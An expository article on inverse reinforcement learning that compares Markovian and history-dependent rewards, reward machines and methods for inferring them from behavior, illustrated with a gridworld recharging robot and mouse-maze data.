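# Simplicity priors for choosing between Markovian and history-dependent rewards

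## Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behavior. The reward is a number that scores each step the agent takes, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and two years later Ng and Russell described the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had already been working on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes recommended using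 that reward were 16 to 24 percent better by the project's measure of quality.

A route planner needs a fitted reward that produces good routes, and it hardly matters whether travelers actually have that reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard is much higher when the goal is to learn what the agent actually prefers. Two rewards can be equally good for imitation and still imply quite different preferences.

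*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot on a grid of colored tiles, which moves one tile north, south, east or west at a time. The robot has to reach a yellow tile (a charger) without touching a red one (lava). If it steps on a blue tile (water), it must step on a brown tile to dry off before it charges.

The robot's *state* describes its situation at one moment, which here is the tile it stands on. Its *actions* are the four moves. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, so it can account for wheels that slip. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy, and a recorded trajectory is called a demonstration. The *reward function* R assigns a number to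 each step. The states, actions, transition function and reward function together form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs some way to add them up. The usual one is the *discounted return*,

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The optimal action in a state is the one with the highest Q.

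### The planner

Inferring a reward from behavior requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behavior. The *planner*, which Skalse and Abate call a "behavioral model", is a map from the agent's reward to its policy, including any biases and limits the agent has. The simplest planner always takes an optimal action. It works poorly for inference because a single mistake by the robot would have probability zero under the robot's true reward, so the observer would have to rule that reward out.

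Most work therefore uses the Boltzmann planner, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)). The number α measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose going left is worth 1.0 and going right 0.8. At α = 0 the agent is equally likely to go either way. At α = 5 it goes left 73 percent of the time, and at α = 50 more than 99.99 percent of the time. For a given α above zero, the more value a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses α = 50 for its gridworlds.

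Economists derive a formula of the same form from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent makes no mistakes, but it has passing likes and dislikes that the observer cannot see. If these follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the agent's choices look random to the observer in the way the formula describes. The Boltzmann planner remains the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces it as the standard model.

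This kind of planner is a default assumption, not a finding about people or animals. Skalse and Abate prove that when an observer infers a reward using such a planner, a small error about the agent's discount factor or the transition function can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They assume that the observer has a specific planner in mind. An observer who must infer both the planner and the reward faces a worse kind of ambiguity.

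### Bayes' rule for rewards

Once the planner is fixed, each candidate reward predicts behavior, and the observer can score the candidates by how well they predicted. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. Start with a prior P(R), a probability for each reward before any behavior comes in. Then watch the agent and record a set D of demonstrations, that is, of states and the actions the agent took in them. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

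P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The middle factor, the likelihood, is the product over all recorded steps of the Boltzmann probability that an agent with reward R would take the recorded action. The full product would also include transition probabilities, such as the chance that a wheel slips, but these are the same for every candidate reward and cancel when rewards are compared.

For two candidate rewards, the rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods to give the odds after the demonstrations. Suppose every recorded action has probability 0.9 under one reward and 0.8 under the other. After twenty steps the likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.8)²⁰, or about 10.5, so an observer who initially thought the second reward five times as probable as the first now thinks the first about twice as probable as the second. If each recorded action has the same probability under both rewards,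 the ratio is 1 however many steps are recorded, and the odds stay equal to the prior odds.

The choice of prior matters, and Ramachandran and Amir offer several. An observer with no opinion can spread the probability evenly over all rewards up to some maximum size. For the many real problems where most states carry negligible reward, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero. For tasks with a goal, where a few states matter a lot and the rest hardly at all, they suggest a prior with peaks at the low and high ends. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, which does not use probabilities, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the agent is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy. A preference for rewards that are mostly close to zero was therefore present from the beginning.

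### Many rewards for one behavior

Different rewards often predict exactly the same behavior. The most trivial example is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, so an observer who assumes an optimal agent can never rule it out. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner can find evidence against it. If all rewards are zero, then all Q-values are zero and the robot should move at random, so a robot that heads straight for the charger gives strong evidence that it doesn't have this reward.

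Other cases remain after the change of planner. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises every Q-value by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ). The Boltzmann policy depends only on differences between Q-values, so it does not change. This may not hold when episodes can end. If charging switches the robot off, a bonus of 1 for every step before that point gives it a reason never to charge. The theorems in Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, allow for this by treating terminal states separately.

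Multiplying every reward by 2 leaves the optimal actions unchanged but doubles the gaps between Q-values. Under the Boltzmann planner, this has the same effect as doubling α. An observer who knows α can detect the change, but one who doesn't can't tell whether the rewards are larger or the robot chooses less randomly.

The less obvious cases are called *potential shaping*. Give each tile a number Φ, its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Adding a constant to every step is the special case where all tiles have the same potential. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting tile and not on the robot's actions. A reward that is positive for each step toward the charger and negative for each step away can thus produce exactly the same behavior as one that is positive on arrival and zero otherwise.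 Skalse and Abate prove that for a Boltzmann planner with known α, two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by redistributing reward among the possible next states without changing the average for each state and action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar result for a close relative of the Boltzmann planner, and adds that rewards for events that never happen under the agent's policy cannot be inferred from its behavior. For an optimal planner, far more rewards give the same policy, since an optimal policy shows which action is best in a state but not by how much.

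The ambiguity these theorems describe can leave it unclear what the agent wants. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which an agent keeps returning to one of them, s₁. From there its usual action leads to s₁, s₂ or s₃, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The agent may value s₁ itself, or it may return there only for the chance of reaching s₂, or of reaching s₃. In a more extreme example, Rawat and Rust define the reward for each action in each state as the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. For the planner in their survey, this reward reproduces the observed behavior perfectly, whatever the agent actually wanted.

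Most of this matters little to the observer as long as the world stays the same, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the inferred reward in new surroundings. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues demonstrated this on the recharging grid. They removed the water and the drying tiles, then used a standard method to infer a reward from demonstrations. A robot maximizing that reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. After they deleted one charging tile, the robot's best route under the same reward and discount factor ran through the lava.

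Observing an agent in a second environment can also help identify its reward. Even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward. But in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, for agents whose choices are somewhat random, observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition functions determines the reward up to a constant. Often, though, the observer has only one environment and a fixed set of recordings.

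### Two explanations of a detour

With the water and the brown tile back in the example, an observer has many recordings of the robot. In each one, the robot starts across a strip of water from the charger, crosses a blue tile, detours to the brown tile, and then drives to the charger. The observer wants to know why it takes the detour.

The robot may value the brown tile in itself. Its reward is then Markovian, meaning that it depends only on where the robot is now and what it does there. Or the robot may value the tile only as a way to dry off after getting wet, because charging while wet doesn't count. This reward is history-dependent, because it depends on whether the robot touched water earlier, which an observer can't tell from its current position. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory for the drying rule, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it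 has already charged while wet. An observer could instead include those bits in the description of the state, which would make the reward Markovian again. Ramachandran and Amir rule out such memory from the start by assuming that the agent's policy does not depend on what it did or saw earlier.

The explanation without memory needs an adjustment to fit the recordings. If the brown tile gave a reward on every visit, a robot willing to make two extra moves to touch it once would make two more to touch it again, and would never charge. A calculation with discounting confirms this. Rewarding only the first visit would require a kind of memory, but a penalty for doubling back to the tile would not, because it depends only on the robot's position and next move. With a suitable penalty, the robot visits the brown tile once and drives on, so both explanations account for every recording. Recordings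 of a dry robot near the brown tile might distinguish them, but the observer has none.

Both explanations fit the behavior equally well, so the odds between them depend only on the prior. A simplicity prior would favor the simpler reward, but which one is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. The Markovian reward needs no memory, but it requires an added penalty for doubling back, and the drying rule takes only a sentence to state. Even once a measure is chosen, it is not obvious that the robot's actual reward should be the one that is shorter to write down.

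## Markovian and history-dependent rewards, and how added memory turns one into the other

Whether a reward needs memory depends on what the state already contains, so both definitions start from a fixed set S of states and a fixed set A of actions. A *Markovian reward* assigns a number to each step:

R : S × A × S → ℝ

The three arguments are the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. Some authors use only the first one or two, which makes no difference here.

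A *history-dependent reward* assigns a number to each finite history of states and actions. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, write it as

R : (S × A)* → ℝ

where the star means sequences of any finite length. The agent still gets a reward at every step, but the reward at step t may depend on the whole history hₜ up to that point. The discounted return becomes

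R(h₁) + γR(h₂) + γ²R(h₃) + …

A Markovian reward is the special case in which only the last step of each history matters.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives a very small example. An agent moves between two states and receives a reward only the first time it enters the second one. Later entries can repeat the same step without the reward, so no function of the step alone can give the correct reward. The recharging robot's drying rule is history-dependent for the same reason, since the same move onto the charger counts only when the robot is dry.

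A *specification* is the yes-or-no version of such a reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define it as a set of acceptable trajectories of some fixed length, which is equivalent to rewarding each trajectory in the set with 1 and all others with 0.

### Scoring whole trajectories

A reward can depend on what happens along a trajectory without being history-dependent. For example, a Markovian reward can subtract something for each step a robot takes onto lava, so it can distinguish a trajectory that reaches the charger through lava from one that goes around. The discounted sum of the step rewards gives every trajectory a score, and so ranks whole trajectories. A utility over final states scores a trajectory only by where it ends, so it would score both routes to the charger equally.

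A Markovian reward can't make the value of one step depend on another. Suppose the robot's trip has two legs. On the first, it drives either through water or over a bridge, and both routes lead to the same tile. On the second, it passes either the brown drying tile or a plain one, and then reaches the charger. All routes are equally long. Let W and B be the discounted reward the robot collects on the first leg by water or by bridge, and D and P the discounted reward it collects on the second leg by the drying tile or the plain tile. The four possible trips have returns W + D, W + P, B + D and B + P.

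Under the drying rule, three of these trips are equally good and the fourth, water followed by the plain tile, is a failure. A Markovian reward that gives the three good trips equal returns must have W + D = B + D, so W = B, and B + D = B + P, so D = P. The failed trip, W + P, then has the same return as the other three, so no Markovian reward agrees with the rule.

A Markovian reward can meet the weaker requirement that the three acceptable trips each beat the failed one. It is enough to set B above W and D above P, which discourages water and encourages the drying tile. This rules out charging while wet, but it also sends a dry robot to dry off, because the best trip is now to take the bridge and then visit the drying tile.

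### Reward machines

An arbitrary function of histories is hard to write down because there are infinitely many histories. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a compact form that covers many useful cases. A *reward machine* has a finite set of nodes, including a starting node and possibly terminal nodes that end the task. Its input at each step is a set of labels, such as "water" or "charger", which a *labeling function* L produces, rather than the state itself. Given its current node and these labels, the machine moves to a next node by a fixed rule δ and outputs a reward.

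Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. In their general version, each node supplies a whole Markovian reward function instead of a single number for each set of labels. A general machine with one node can therefore express any Markovian reward, and extra nodes are needed only for memory. But one node may hold a separate number for every possible step, so a machine with few nodes can take many bits to write down.

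In the recharging task, for example, the robot might earn a reward of 1 for its first charge, provided it is dry and has not touched lava. The machine below implements this rule with three nodes. Each cell gives the next node and the reward.

| Current node | Water | Drying tile | Charger | Lava | Other tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Wet, 0 | Dry, 0 | Over, 1 | Over, 0 | Dry, 0 |
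| Wet | Wet, 0 | Dry, 0 | Over, 0 | Over, 0 | Wet, 0 |
| Over | Over, 0 | Over, 0 | Over, 0 | Over, 0 | Over, 0 |

If the robot crosses water, visits the drying tile, crosses a plain tile and reaches the charger, the machine goes from Dry to Wet, returns to Dry, stays there for one step and ends at Over. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The robot never earns a reward for visiting the drying tile, but without that visit the last reward would also be 0.

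The drying rule's two bits of memory (whether the robot is wet, and whether it has already charged while wet) have four settings, but the machine has only three nodes. Once the robot has charged while wet, it has failed whether or not it dries off later, so two of the settings can share the node Over. A successful charge can lead to the same node because the machine outputs no further reward after it. Topper and colleagues also use three nodes for their version of this task.

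Reward machines cannot express every history-dependent reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that a machine can separate histories only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. Regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors, allow sequences, loops and conditions but not a count with no upper limit, so no reward machine can make the reward depend on how many times the agent has visited a state in total. Thiébaux and colleagues mention another pattern that regular expressions can't describe, a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right.

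### The product of environment and machine

To make the machine's reward Markovian, put its current node into the state. If the environment is in state s and the machine is at node u, the *augmented state* is the pair (s, u). One step then works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with its usual probability T(s, a, s′).
2. The labeling function gives the labels L(s, a, s′) for this step.
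3. The machine moves to the node u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs its reward.
4. The new augmented state is (s′, u′).

The machine's move involves no chance, so the transition function of the enlarged process is

T′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, called the *product* of the environment and the machine. Its reward depends only on the current augmented state, the action and the next augmented state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. On an eight-by-eight grid, the robot's 64 tiles become 192 augmented states. Driving onto the charger from a given tile is now a different step for each machine state, with a reward of 1 from Dry and 0 from Wet. The robot's policy can also depend on the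 machine state, so from the same tile it can head for the charger when dry and for the drying tile when wet.

The idea is older than reward machines. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, noted that a rich enough state space makes history-dependent rewards Markovian, but that building one by hand is often difficult. In their method, the user attaches values to formulas of a temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "the robot has not dried off since it last touched water". An algorithm then constructs the enlarged decision process automatically.

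The construction works because many facts about the past can be updated one step at a time. For example, the robot is wet if it is on water now, or if it was wet one step ago and is not on the drying tile now. Updating this fact requires only its previous value and the current tile, so a single bit replaces the history. Thiébaux and colleagues describe how to apply the same method to every part of a longer formula.

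The amount of memory this takes varies a lot. Rewarding only the first achievement of a goal takes one bit. Thiébaux and colleagues note that if the reward depends on whether a condition held exactly k steps ago, the process must remember whether it held at each of the last k steps, which takes k bits. For k = 10, this multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024, although the rule is hardly longer to state in English than for k = 1.

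Researchers have therefore tried to add as little memory as possible. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) wrote that their 1996 algorithm could produce the smallest enlarged process. Brafman and colleagues disagree, and obtain a smallest one by minimizing each formula's automaton. The 1996 algorithm keeps enough history to give the right reward under every policy, but Bacchus and colleagues observed in 1997 that the optimal policy may need less. For example, an agent rewarded for prompt deliveries does not need to remember when an order came in if bad weather makes the delivery too risky to attempt.

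Missing memory is fairly easy to detect when the rewards are visible. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, look for reward conflicts, where the same state, action and next state appear twice with different rewards. They then search for the smallest reward machine that removes every conflict, starting with two nodes and adding one whenever the search fails. This assumes that the rewards contain no noise. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, point out that with noisy rewards such a search may find no machine, or one that grows very large as it fits the noise. Their own machines output probability distributions, so two rewards can differ without any difference in history. An observer doing inverse reinforcement learning doesn't see the rewards, and so can't look for these conflicts.

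### Why the state description has to stay fixed

In the extreme case of the product, the augmented state is the entire history so far. Any history-dependent reward is then a function of the current state, so it is Markovian by definition, even if no reward machine can express it. If the observer may redescribe the state freely, every agent's reward therefore counts as Markovian, and no recording of the agent could show otherwise.

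The same thing happens in less extreme ways. If the robot had a moisture sensor and the observer included its reading in the state, the drying rule would need no added memory, as long as the reading always matched the rule's definition of wet. Hyde and Santos mention that researchers trained agents on several successive frames of Atari games instead of one. A reward that depended on motion would be history-dependent if the state were a single frame but Markovian if it were a stack of frames, even though the game itself had not changed.

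There are two ways to make it meaningful to ask whether a reward is Markovian. One is to fix the state description in advance and ask whether the reward is a function of it. The other is to allow augmented states but penalize the added memory, so that extra nodes or bits are justified only if they fit the behavior better or simplify the rest of the reward enough to offset the penalty. The penalty for keeping the whole history would be very large. A robot with four possible moves has more than a million possible sequences of ten moves, whereas the machine for the recharging task has three nodes. The simplicity priors discussed here take the second approach, and which explanation they favor depends on the size of the penalty.

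### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, take the first approach. They hold the environment and its states fixed and ask which tasks a Markovian reward can convey to a reward-maximizing agent. The designer may state the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of a given length. They prove that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markovian reward can convey.

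The main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. A trajectory that passes through s₀ and then s₁ is therefore good if it uses both actions and bad if it repeats one. The two good trajectories have returns R(s₀, a₁) + γR(s₁, a₂) and R(s₀, a₂) + γR(s₁, a₁). The two bad ones have returns R(s₀, a₁) + γR(s₁, a₁) and R(s₀, a₂) + γR(s₁, a₂). Both pairs add up to the same total, so the good trajectories can't both have higher returns than the bad ones. According to Abel and colleagues, changing the discount factor or the transition function doesn't help. A more natural example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where going north forever is as good as going east forever but mixing the two is wrong.

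They also prove the earlier point about equal and unequal merit from the drying rule. When three of four policies are acceptable, there may be no Markovian reward that makes all three exactly optimal, even though one exists that makes each of them better than the fourth. Another theorem shows that a task may have a suitable Markovian reward in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

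Given a finite environment and a task, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists, and return one if it does. A policy's value is a sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming can solve for the rewards. Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people care about, so the exact shares are weak evidence of how often real goals need memory.

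A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), gives an exact condition for when a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markovian reward. The set must consist of all policies that stick to a list of permitted actions for each state, including those that choose at random among permitted actions. "Always move in the same direction" fails because the lists would have to permit all four directions in every state, which would also permit turning. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that rewards with several numbers per step can characterize every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

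Adding memory to the state can also make a Markovian reward sufficient. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reviews the example with two states and notes that a simple way of constructing the state resolves it. For instance, if the state includes the agent's last action, a Markovian reward can favor choosing a different one or, on the grid, repeating the last direction. Abel and colleagues state that their theorems assume a fixed state space, and they leave history-based rewards to future work.

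These results are about what a designer can ask for, and they are of limited help to an observer. The condition on lists of permitted actions implies that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is the unique optimal policy for some Markovian reward, because exactly one policy satisfies the lists when each contains a single action. The robot that crosses the water, visits the drying tile once and drives to the charger never has to act differently on the same tile, so its detour always has a Markovian explanation.

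## What behavior shows about memory when the planner is known

Some agents, unlike the recharging robot on its detour, act differently on the same tile depending on what happened earlier. If the observer knows the planner, such behavior can rule out every Markovian reward before the observer applies any prior.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, use this fact to develop a method for inferring reward machines. Their observer knows the environment and sees the states, the labels and the agent's actions, but not the rewards or the machine's nodes.

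### The maximum-entropy planner

The method assumes a planner that maximizes discounted reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + λH(π(· | sₜ)))]

H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and about 1.39 if it chooses evenly among four. The number λ, which is above zero, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is

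π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), where V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with α = 1/λ, except that Q now includes the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later.

For any reward, this planner has exactly one optimal policy, which gives every action positive probability. If the reward is Markovian, the agent's prospects from a state don't depend on what happened before. Since the optimal policy is unique, the agent must then choose actions with the same probabilities each time it is in that state.

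### Same state, different history

An observer can check this by writing down the agent's action probabilities for each state and each sequence of labels so far. Shehab and colleagues call this table the *prefix tree policy*. They prove that if two label sequences lead to different action probabilities in the same state, the two sequences must leave the reward machine in different nodes. If the node were the same, the augmented state would be the same, and so would the action probabilities, because the agent's policy is a function of the augmented state.

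A single contrast of this kind rules out a machine with one node, because such a machine is always in the same node. By the argument from uniqueness, the contrast also rules out every other Markovian reward. For example, suppose a robot on some tile usually heads for the brown drying tile if it has touched water and for the charger if it hasn't. Under this planner, no reward that depends only on tiles and moves can produce both habits, however complicated it is.

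In the original example, the two explanations of the detour tied because no recording showed a dry robot near the brown tile. But a maximum-entropy robot takes every possible move now and then, so some robots will dry off and then stray back to a tile they crossed while wet. Suppose the observer has seen enough wet robots on this tile to be sure that they step toward the brown tile 90 percent of the time. A Markovian reward then predicts that dry robots do the same. If dry robots actually turn away 80 percent of the time, each turn away is eight times as probable under the drying rule as under the Markovian reward. Five robots turning away in a row give a likelihood ratio of about 33,000, which would outweigh most priors. When λ is smaller, robots stray less often and the observer has to wait longer for this evidence.

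### When the behavior needs no memory

The converse of the lemma is false. Two histories can lead to the same action probabilities in every state and still leave the machine in different nodes, because an agent may track something that doesn't affect its actions. An observer who finds no contrasts can therefore conclude that some Markovian reward would explain the behavior, but not that the agent's reward is Markovian.

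To see why, take any policy π that depends only on the current state and gives every action positive probability. Define the reward as

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

Rawat and Rust's reward for their planner has the same form. Now suppose the agent considers some other policy π′. In each state, its expected reward plus entropy bonus is

Σ π′(a | s) [λ log π(a | s) − λ log π′(a | s)]

This is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π′ and π, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The agent therefore gets 0 in every state where it follows π and less than 0 wherever it deviates, so π is the unique optimal policy.

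For example, let λ be 1 and suppose the robot goes north from a tile with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. The reward is −0.36 for going north and −2.30 for each other move. The robot's policy has an average reward of −0.94 and an entropy bonus of 0.94, for a total score of 0. Always going north would score −0.36, and choosing evenly among the four directions would score −0.43.

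Under this planner, then, a Markovian reward can explain an agent's complete policy exactly when the policy itself needs no memory.

The result changes if rewards may depend only on labels. This is true of the machines that Shehab and colleagues infer, which output one number for each node and label. On a grid of 16 tiles with four labels, a one-node machine has four numbers to set, while a policy with four moves per tile has 48 free probabilities. Most memoryless policies are therefore not optimal for any one-node machine of this type.

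The Markovian explanation of the detour needed a penalty for doubling back, which a reward that depends only on labels can't include. So if the reward depends only on labels, the detour is evidence of memory, even though the robot never acts differently on the same tile. This evidence is only as strong as the assumption that nothing except the labels affects the robot's reward.

### Contrasts with other causes

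The same-state test depends heavily on the optimal policy being unique. A planner that always acts optimally may still be free to choose among equally good actions. If the charger is to the northeast on an open grid, going north first is as good as going east first. A robot could alternate between the two from one trip to the next, or go north only if its last move was east. It would then act differently on the same tile after different histories, even though its reward depends only on reaching the charger. An observer who applied the lemma would wrongly conclude that the reward depends on history, when only the tie-breaking rule does.

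If an optimal planner can break ties arbitrarily, no behavior can rule out a Markovian reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including those that depend on history. Behavior can provide some evidence against a Markovian reward if the observer assumes that the agent breaks ties at random or by a rule that ignores the past. The maximum-entropy planner avoids the problem because it gives tied actions equal probability.

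Memory can also come from what the agent has learned. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) distinguishes memory that an agent needs because it can't observe everything from memory that its task requires. A robot that doesn't know where the charger is will search for it on the first trip and drive straight there on the second. Its actions on a given tile change even if its reward stays the same. The lemma excludes this case by assuming that the agent sees the full state and knows how the environment works. If the planner is unknown, the memory could also be part of the planner itself, which is part of the wider problem of separating planners from rewards.

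### Machines that behavior cannot separate

Many reward machines fit the same behavior, even when the planner and the full table of action probabilities are known. Shehab and colleagues call two machines *policy-equivalent* in a given environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. Machines that output the same rewards for every label sequence are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can output different rewards. For machines with one node, policy equivalence reduces to the familiar ambiguity of Markovian rewards, such as potential shaping. A reward machine is *minimal* if no policy-equivalent machine has fewer nodes.

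A minimal machine can leave out something the agent cares about. In one of their examples, a robot moving three colored blocks among three piles has to build arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. The true machine has four nodes. If the robot succeeds, it enters a node that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through d, it immediately gets a reward of 0.2 and then enters a node that gives 0 forever. Nothing the robot does in either final node affects its reward, so it moves the blocks at random in both, and its behavior is the same after success as after failure.

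The search found more than 1,000 ways to connect four nodes that fit the behavior, but only one way to connect three, apart from differences in the nodes' names. Three nodes are enough because both outcomes can share one final node, as they share Over in the recharging machine. The reward for success can then be given on the step that enters this node. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in these examples, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10 on arrival, so a single reward of 10 has the same effect. The two rewards would not be equivalent at a different discount factor.

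### Searching for the smallest machine

To find a minimal machine, Shehab and colleagues turn the problem into a Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT problem. This is a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, and a program called a SAT solver either finds values that meet all the conditions or shows that there are none. For a machine with n nodes, there is one variable for each combination of two nodes and a label, and it is true if that label moves the machine from the first node to the second. The conditions are as follows:

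- Each label leads from each node to exactly one next node.
- If two label sequences produce different action probabilities in some shared state, then starting from the initial node they must end in different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a *negative example*.
- If a label moves the machine into a node, the same label keeps it there. This condition is optional. It suits tasks in which only the order of events matters, and it excludes a rule such as "stay on the pad for three steps".

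The search starts with n = 1 and adds a node whenever the solver finds no solution. In the recharging task, the sequences "other tile" and "water, other tile" can end on the same tile with different action probabilities. Both sequences would end in the same node if there were only one, and the probabilities would then have to match, so the search tries two nodes. A robot that has already charged has no reward left to pursue and moves at random. This differs from both dry and wet behavior, so a third node is needed.

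Once the solver has determined the connections between the machine's nodes, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method finds the rewards that the machine outputs. The recordings of the detour contain no negative examples, so the solver would accept a machine with one node. The failure would appear only in the second stage, when no choice of rewards for the labels reproduced the detour.

### How long the histories have to be

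An agent might behave as if it had no memory for a hundred steps and then change. For any fixed length of history, a machine with enough nodes can delay the change beyond it, so no finite amount of observation is sufficient unless the observer limits the number of nodes in advance. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the machine has at most u_max nodes and the environment has |S| states, histories of length |S| · u_max² are enough to recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

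In the proof, the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side in the environment. At each step, the current state and the two machines' nodes form one of at most |S| · u_max² combinations. A history longer than this must visit some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter history that ends in the same state with both machines in the same nodes. So if a long pair of histories shows that the candidate is wrong, a pair within the bound does too.

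The main example is a patrol task on a grid of 16 tiles divided into four rooms. The agent has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order, repeatedly, and receives a reward of 1 each time it completes the round. An agent in room B heads for C if it came from A, but for D if it has already been to C. The true machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4², or 256 steps, but in practice histories of six steps were enough. The solver found six solutions, which differ only in how they name the three nodes other than the starting one.

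Here, the optional condition on repeated labels cut the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from about 7 seconds to less than 1. The environment's layout also matters. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the shortest label sequence that reaches the last node grew from three labels to five, and they used nine-step histories to recover the same machine.

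These results assume that the observer knows the action probabilities exactly. An observer with finitely many demonstrations has to estimate them, and two estimates can differ by chance. That difference could create a false negative example, which could force the search to add a node that the agent's reward doesn't have. For this case, Shehab and colleagues replace the SAT problem with a weighted version in which the solver may violate some conditions for a penalty.

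They applied it to 200 recordings of mice in a maze, each 22 steps long, with a limit of two nodes. The result was a single two-node machine, which fits how thirsty mice behave. They head for the water port first, and after drinking they switch to other activities such as exploring. This is good evidence that the mice's position in the maze does not fully determine what they do next. It is weaker evidence that their reward is history-dependent, because an observer who included thirst in the state could call the same reward Markovian. The port also refilled only every 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just drunk has a reason to leave even if its desire for water hasn't changed.

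### When the labels are unknown too

So far the observer has known which features of the environment the reward machine reads. If the observer has the labels wrong, there may be no machine that fits. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example where the learner sees rewards but has mistaken beliefs about where the obstacles are. Two trajectories then appear to have the same sequence of labels, yet only one earns a reward. A reward machine must give the same output for the same sequence of labels, so none can fit both.

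In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues infer the labels along with the machine from an observer's record of only states and actions. They add variables for each state's label to the SAT problem, and negative examples become pairs of state sequences instead of label sequences. The sufficient length is again |S| · u_max². Unknown labels don't increase it, because the current state determines the label that each of the two machines reads.

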